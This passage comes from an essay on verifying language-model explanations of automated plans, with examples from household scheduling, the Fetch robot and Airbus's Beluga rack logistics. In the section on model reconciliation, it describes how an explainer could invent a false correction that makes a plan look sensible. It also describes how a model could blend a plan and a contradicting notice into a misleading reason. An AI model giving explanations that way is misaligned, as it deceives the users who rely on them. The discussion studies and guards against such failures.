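If the original has five facts and the reconstruction has four, three of them correct, soundness is 75% and completeness is 60%. Low soundness suggests that the explanation added something, and low completeness suggests that it left something out. The researchers require perfect soundness but treat completeness as a matter of editorial judgment, because a reader may not need every step of a long path. A completeness check could catch the missing match only if the evidence listed giving up the match as a fact to report.

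A small network trained for this task produced explanations that passed the soundness test 90.0% of the time. The best of 16 pairings of general language models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both writer and reader, passed 76.1% of the time. The comparison favors the small network because, for the harder types of certificate, it generated 37 versions and kept the one whose reconstruction covered the most facts, while each pair of language models had one attempt. When the network used a single setting throughout, its explanations passed only 61.7% of the time.

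The researchers call 90.0% a lower bound, because the reconstructing network also failed on about 3.6% of texts known to be correct. But they used the same network to choose the best of the 37 versions and to grade it, which could favour wrong texts that the network wrongly accepts. In 20 of the 42 failed explanations, every name was genuine but appeared in the wrong role, so tracing names to a source would not have caught the errors.

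Language models usually did better when paired with themselves than with other models, perhaps because a model can interpret its own shorthand. A dispatcher doesn't know that shorthand, so a reader model from a different company is a more realistic stand-in for the dispatcher.

Researchers in mathematics, law and software have used similar round trips for longer. They mostly start with a sentence, translate it into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and sometimes translate that English into a formula again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats agreement between the two formulas as necessary but not sufficient, because matching errors in both directions would go undetected. When the formulas disagree, a language model examines all four texts to find which translation went wrong. The prompt in *FOL-Proof* tells the model to describe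 each formula as written and not to repair it, since a correction would hide the mistake the check is meant to find.

These checks have a mixed record. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and a rival method 0.85. F1 falls with both missed errors and false alarms. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was right, and instead checks whether each clause in the original has a counterpart in the translation, and vice versa. Explanations of plans have the advantage that their evidence is formal from the start, so the final comparison can be exact.

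### Can an automatic grader replace these checks?

It would be much easier to have a program grade the prose directly, and many researchers do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies that use language models to help decide whether software works correctly, and recommends asking what evidence supports a verdict. The evidence for a re-planning test's verdict is a planner run, while an LLM judge that sees only the explanation has to rely on what it learned in training.

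Some graders measure how closely a text resembles a reference text. One of them, BERTScore, uses a language model to match words with similar meanings. In the compliance study, sound explanations averaged 0.95 and unsound ones 0.88. The gap is small because most unsound explanations had only one wrong fact, which barely changes the wording. Simpler measures count shared words and give more weight to rare ones, so swapping "or" for "and" would barely change the score. *VeriTrans* (2026) reports such a score, with the caveat that it does not test whether a sentence and a formula mean the same thing.

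Different scoring methods can also give different results for the same answers. When An and colleagues graded their transit explainer with FactCC and BERTScore, the GPT version's first answers scored 72% on one and 88% on the other. They report no human ratings that could show which score is more accurate. Keyword checks, such as the one for the frozen-lake explanations, show only that a text contains certain words.

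LLM judges can at least take the evidence into account. But when two of them were compared with human labels on explanations of plans in the rover study, one was barely acceptable and the other was no better than chance. General quality scores don't help either. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every version that used a language model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, while faithfulness ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. When a smaller model from the same family derived the predictions, the faithfulness of the checked explanations fell from 0.46 to 0.28, though they still ranked first. This suggests that an automatic grader is more useful for choosing between two explainers than for estimating how often either is wrong.

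Agreement with people is an imperfect standard too, since the experts in Feustel and colleagues' study hardly agreed with each other about correctness. An organisation can avoid the problem by planting errors. It would take explanations it knows are correct and change a number, swap an "or" for an "and" or remove the goal that an alternative would fail to achieve. It would then count how many of the altered texts the grader rejects, and how many unaltered texts the grader rejects by mistake. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often measure how closely a new test resembles an existing one than whether it catches planted errors.

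### What to show when a claim fails

Deleting a false claim is simple, but it can make the remaining text misleading. If the program removes "if you gave up the match" because it can't parse the condition, the remaining sentence, "You could cook this evening", passes every factual check but misleads the parent again. The program therefore has to check the edited text too, including against the rule about lost goals.

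If the generated text keeps failing the checks, the explainer can fall back on fixed wording. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) generates sentences without a language model. A person tags each action in the planning model with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "to the kitchen", and the program adds causal links from the plan. When asked why a robot took a piece of paper, the program answers that this "will allow me to later place the paper at the office shelf". The program cannot invent a motive because the link comes from the plan's structure.

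In a survey of 42 people, more than 80% correctly explained why certain actions were in a plan when the description included causal links, compared with about half when it didn't. The survey partly tested reading, because the links state the answers. Participants also wanted to know the reasons behind the actions, which causal links don't supply. For example, a link can show that taking the paper makes it possible to shelve it, but not why the plan does this instead of sending another robot, which might also work. Templates can also contain errors, as the misleading average delay in the transit explainer showed, but a designer has to fix a bad template only once.

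A system can also show the evidence next to each statement. Ho and colleagues' rover assistant can trace each fact it takes from code or data to a specific version of a file. This is useful to an engineer, but a scientist or a parent needs something easier to read. For the omission in the example, two short lists would be enough: shopping and the match for the current plan, and shopping and dinner for the alternative. The parent could then see what the sentence leaves out. A citation alone may do harm, because the dermatology physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer mostly gave up their own right one.

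The last resort is to tell the user that no answer is available, and an ordinary program should make that decision. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The models could declare a task impossible, but they did so in under 10% of attempts at the impossible tasks and almost never for the others. They tended to treat tasks as solvable. Models stronger than those tested, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, probably do better, but a planner that can prove a task impossible makes the guess unnecessary.

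The wording of a refusal also matters, because "no answer" can mean several things. The planner may have proved that no plan includes both dinner and the match, or it may have run out of time. It may have found two plans equally good, so that there is no reason for choosing one over the other, or the search record that held the reason may be gone. The parent needs to respond differently to each result, and a template can state each result in a sentence.

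## What if the planner's own model is wrong or incomplete?

If the sports club moves the match to the morning and nobody updates the planning model, an explainer will still answer that the parent can't cook dinner because cooking and the match both need the evening. The answer passes every check against the planner, and the parent doesn't cook dinner even though there was time.

The answer at least includes the outdated assumption, so a parent who has heard from the club can object to it. "Dinner doesn't fit into today's plan" would be just as faithful but would give the parent no specific assumption to challenge.

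### When the reader's picture differs from the planner's

A plan can look odd because the planning model contains something the reader doesn't know. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat explanation as a way to close that gap. They criticize earlier explanations as a "soliloquy" that justified the plan by the planner's own model as if the reader shared it.

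Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive, and put the block down. A reader who doesn't know that the robot may topple expects three steps and sees tucking the arm as a waste of time.

To reconcile the two, a program writes the reader's picture of the robot in the same format as the planning model and compares them. The planning model contains three facts that the reader's picture lacks: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An explanation is a set of such corrections. It is complete if, once the reader accepts it,

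cost of the plan = cost of the cheapest plan

with both costs worked out in the reader's corrected picture. The program searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. If every step costs 1, the single corrections work out as follows.

| Correction the reader accepts | Shortest plan the reader then expects | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | One step too long |
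| Driving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps | As short as possible |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps, lowering the torso instead of tucking the arm | Unworkable, because the torso stays up |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | 3 steps | One step too long |

The tucked-arm correction is enough by itself, and it is the explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues give. But if the reader later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, and still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan looks unworkable again. One extra sentence, saying that tucking the arm lowers the torso, prevents this and makes the explanation monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues use that term for an explanation that nothing else the reader learns from the planning model can undermine. Listing every difference would also be safe, but for a large planning model nobody would read the list.

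One shortcut is to list only the differences that concern actions in the plan. According to a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), this is enough to show the reader that the plan would work, but not that it is the best one. If the reader also wrongly believes that Fetch could push the block across the floor, the explanation won't correct that belief, because pushing isn't in the plan.

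The method assumes that a program has a formal model of how the reader understands the problem, and that the reader can plan as well as the planner. Neither assumption holds for a dispatcher or a parent. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that this model would have to be learned in practice. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* reports that the method's explanations have been useful in many scenarios, even though people are not perfectly rational.

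### Who should change?

A false correction can also make a plan look sensible. If the explainer told the reader that Fetch must finish with its arm tucked, the four-step plan would again be as short as possible, and the reader would be satisfied without learning anything about toppling. The search by Chakraborti and colleagues prevents this by accepting only corrections that come from the planning model. A language model asked to make a plan understandable has no such restriction. Researchers have begun to study the problem, and the programme for ICAPS's 2026 *HAXP* workshop includes a paper called "How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?"

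The same restriction means that corrections run only from the planner to the reader, which is a problem when the reader is an expert. For example, an engineer might fit Fetch with a heavier base that lets it drive with its arm out and its torso raised, while the planning model still has the old rules. If the engineer asks why the robot tucks its arm, the explainer replies that driving requires it. This explanation is complete and as short as possible, but it is wrong about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a reader could negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but their method doesn't support this.

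Their calculation is still useful because it finds the disagreement regardless of who is right. The explainer only has to phrase the result as a question: "This plan assumes that the robot can't drive with its arm out. Is that still true?" If the engineer answers no, a program can remove the rule and plan again. The new plan will still have four steps because the planning model also requires a lowered torso for driving. The program has to ask about that rule too before it can show the three-step plan.

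The planning model shouldn't change for everybody because of one objection, though. Experts are sometimes wrong, and a toppled robot is worse than a wasted step. It seems sensible to treat the change as provisional until whoever is responsible for the fact in question confirms it. The dispatcher can confirm whether Ben has a licence, but the people who built or modified Fetch should confirm whether it is stable.

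The planner can also change its plan instead of changing the reader's understanding or the model. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) proposes choosing a plan that needs less explanation, either from among equally good plans or by accepting a slightly worse one. The plan still has to work in the planning model, so Fetch would not drive with its arm out just because an uninformed reader expected it to. The method doesn't help the engineer either, because the planning model rejects the engineer's three-step plan.

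### Moving aircraft parts at Airbus

In one Airbus planning problem, the experts know things that the planning model doesn't contain. Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft carry wings and other large parts between factories, each on a frame called a jig. At the assembly site, workers unload the jigs in a fixed order and store them on racks until the production lines need them. The production lines also need them in a set order. The empty jigs go back to the racks and leave on a later flight.

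Only the jigs at the two ends of a rack can come out, so if the factory needs the middle one of three, somebody first has to move one of the others to another rack. Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues say in *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations* that such a swap takes 30 minutes. When flights or production schedules change, experienced engineers replan by hand, which can take two hours. Blocking the racks could delay production and cost millions of euros in penalties.

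The engineers also prefer to keep one rack empty in case the flight schedule changes, to put small jigs on small racks, and to keep empty jigs near the aircraft and full ones near the factory. Gnad and colleagues consider it infeasible to represent all of this fully in the planning model, and they doubt that a planner's output would still work when flights are uncertain.

Some of the difficulty is computational. Eifler and colleagues found that methods which account for chance were too slow for the full-sized problem, so their software plans as if the flight schedule were certain. It also plans one flight at a time, taking the racks as the previous plan left them. An explainer could therefore faithfully report that tomorrow's flight needs two swaps because of where the jigs are, even though a different plan for today would have avoided both.

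### The explanation challenge

Airbus and TUPLES, an EU research project on trustworthy planning, turned the Beluga problem into a public competition. AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Beluga™ Airbus Competition Challenge* (2025) announced two tracks on finding good plans and one on explaining them, with a prize budget of €5,000.

In the explanation track, an explainer received a finished plan and a question. Gnad and colleagues list six kinds of question. Three are about particular steps, such as why a jig is on one rack and not another, or why one jig goes onto its rack before another. The other three are how to reduce the number of swaps, how to keep one rack always empty, and what would happen if a rack closed for maintenance. The explainer had to determine whether the alternative raised by the question was possible, describe its consequences and compare it with the plan.

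Even these questions can be ambiguous. A jig may go onto the same rack twice, once full and once empty, and "why is it there?" could refer to either time. The instructions didn't settle this, so Gnad and colleagues chose to answer about the first. None of the three tasks involved checking whether the planning model was right.

A team from Linköping University won the track. According to WASP, a Swedish research programme that funds some of the team's members, the system generated hypothetical versions of the problem to identify what mattered in the real one. A language model then turned the analysis into explanations for engineers with no background in AI. The team describes the method in a workshop paper, *Explainable Planning via Counterfactual Task Analysis for the Beluga Challenge and Beyond* (Gestrin, Söderholm et al., 2025).

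Gigante and colleagues distinguish hypothetical changes to a problem that make at least one plan have the desired property, which answer a question in a weak sense, from changes that make every valid plan have it, which answer it in a strong sense. If an engineer asks how to keep a rack empty, opening another rack might make this possible, but the planner could still return a plan that fills both. Closing the rack to new jigs would guarantee it, provided the rack starts empty. An explainer that confuses the two kinds of change will present a possible result as a guaranteed one.

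This style of explanation also helps experts find errors in the planning model, because it states a condition they can check. An engineer who saw trailer FT1 come back from the workshop that morning could notice the error if told that "one swap would be enough if trailer FT1 were available", but not if told only that the plan needs two swaps.

The win shows that the judges preferred this entry to its rivals, but WASP's announcement gives no error rates and doesn't report whether anybody compared the language model's sentences with the analysis behind them. Gnad, who led the winning team, and other colleagues later tried a different approach with PlanPilot on 48 solvable problems from the challenge. Even a planner built to find optimal plans found them for only 31 of the problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The test was computational and involved no engineers.

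### What the engineers could use

The TUPLES researchers also built a demonstrator for the engineers who plan the racks. The engineers could plan by hand or choose a planner, set limits such as "fewer than two swaps", and mark trailers or racks as out for maintenance. When no plan met the limits, the software showed a conflict set, such as sending part 12 to production with trailer FT1 in maintenance, no swaps and one rack kept empty. The engineer could then allow a swap, delay the part or postpone the maintenance. The software could also estimate how far a plan fell short of the best one.

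When the demonstrator concludes that something "cannot" be done, it may not have proved it. It has two ways of finding conflicts. The quick one uses a planner that makes a limited number of attempts of limited length, so its failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The thorough one uses a solver called Aries. In plaans' public code repository, *Experiments with the Beluga planning domain*, the Aries version of the planning model caps the number of swaps, and its developers warn that this may prevent them from proving a problem unsolvable in general.

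Suppose the cap is three swaps, and an engineer wants part 12 delivered with one rack kept empty, however many swaps it takes. The solver finds no plan and reports that the two goals conflict. A language model then writes that they are impossible together. This is faithful to the solver's result, but a fourth swap, which would take half an hour, might have solved the problem. If the engineer had asked for at most two swaps, the cap would have made no difference. A template could print the cap next to every such answer, or a program could raise the cap and try again.

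In their notes, the developers refer to a later discussion of what the cap means for explanations, but in April 2025 that section contained only the word "TODO". They also marked the limits on swaps and the empty-rack rule as needing more testing, although these are among the limits the engineers care about most. The engineers may have used a better-tested version.

In May 2025, the engineers tried the demonstrator on representative samples of the real data at the Airbus plant in Finkenwerder, Hamburg. Eifler and colleagues, who built the software and include an Airbus employee, report that the engineers appreciated the explainable advice, felt less stress and stayed in full control. They don't give the number of participants, the tasks or any comparison with the usual way of working.

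It is also unclear how much a language model was involved. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project used the IPEXCO platform, with its chat interface, for the Beluga problem, but the paper on the demonstrator doesn't mention a language model. The engineers may therefore have approved the conflict sets and not a language model's wording of them.

CORDIS places most of the project's technologies at level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale (validated in a laboratory) and some demonstrators at levels 5 to 7. AI-on-Demand Platform's *The TUPLES project published 68 publications on Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling* (2026) also describes the evaluation as taking place in a laboratory. These results don't show whether such explanations prevent bad decisions in daily use at an airline or factory.

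### When a document and the planner disagree

Manuals, safety rules and maintenance notices can supply information the planning model lacks. In the rover study, adding documents made answers more faithful, though the assistant still failed on features the documents left out. Documents that contradict the planner are a harder case.

Suppose a notice closes rack 3 for maintenance until Friday, but the planning model lists the rack as open, and Wednesday's plan puts jig 7 there. An engineer asks why. A language model that has both the plan and the notice might answer that jig 7 goes on rack 3, which will be available once maintenance is finished. The plan supports the first half of this answer and the notice supports the second, but the planner never took the maintenance into account, and the jig arrives two days before the rack reopens. The answer makes a conflict between the plan and the notice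 look like a reason for the plan.

There are reasons to expect this kind of blending, though how often it happens in explanations of plans is unknown. The engineer who asks "why" assumes there is a good reason, and language models often accept such assumptions. The prompt usually calls for one answer and doesn't specify which source takes precedence. An account that smoothly combines both sources also reads more like a finished explanation than one that reports their disagreement.

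Liu and colleagues' advice to decide in advance which source takes precedence helps, but one ranking won't do for every question. If the engineer asks why the planner chose rack 3, the planning model is the authority even when it is wrong, because the planner worked from it. If the engineer asks whether jig 7 can go there on Wednesday, the notice should win, provided it is current. A useful answer keeps the two apart:

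> The planner chose rack 3 because the planning model lists it as open. Monday's maintenance notice closes it until Friday, so this plan won't work on Wednesday. With rack 3 closed, the planner uses rack 5 and needs one more swap.

The last sentence requires another planner run. The date also matters because the notice could be the outdated source, in which case a person has to check.

An ordinary program can detect some of these conflicts by checking the plan against a constraint that someone has written from the notice. This catches plans that do something a document forbids, but it misses cases where the planning model forbids something the document allows, because the plan then complies with both the model and the document. At the Airbus site, for instance, two mobile racks let workers load one flight while they unload the previous one. If a planning model allowed for only one mobile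 rack, its plans would be slower than necessary but would break no rule in the manual. An explainer would faithfully report that loading has to wait. To catch that error, the program has to check both the plan's steps and the stated reason against the manual.

### Getting corrections into the planning model

Gnad and colleagues describe the practical approach to the Beluga problem as generating a plan, asking for explanations and refining the plan if necessary. But if an engineer fixes only the plan, the error in the planning model will return the next day.

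IPEXCO goes a little further and lets users add goals as they explore. For the Beluga problem, these can include rules such as "this jig never goes on that rack", so an engineer could record by hand that rack 3 is closed by adding one such rule for each jig. But added goals can only narrow the planner's choices, so an engineer who knows that a rule in the model is too strict can't loosen it this way.

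The conflict sets don't reveal such errors to the user either. Eifler and Fouilhé state that the conflicts they analyse come from causes such as limited resources, limited time or competing objectives, not from inconsistencies in the planning model. But if somebody enters a truck's fuel as 10 litres instead of 100, three deliveries will conflict exactly as they would if fuel were really short, and the explainer will advise the user to give one up. The explainer could help by showing the fuel figure with the conflict and asking the user whether it is right.

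A more systematic method is constraint acquisition, in which a program learns the rules of a problem by asking an expert about examples. It might show an engineer a large jig on a small rack and ask whether that is acceptable. Experts have little time for this. CORDIS reports that TUPLES researchers used machine learning to choose better questions and cut the number by up to 72%. With fewer questions, however, a single mistaken answer could do more damage. CORDIS doesn't report how often the resulting rules were right, or whether working experts answered the questions.

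Objections to explanations could supply some of those questions without extra work. A dispatcher who replies that Ben does have a licence identifies a particular rule and case. A program could then change the rule in a copy of the planning model, answer the original question again and replan some past days whose schedules the dispatcher had approved. If the new schedules look worse to the dispatcher, the correction was probably too broad. For example, Ben may be licensed for the van but not for the lorry.
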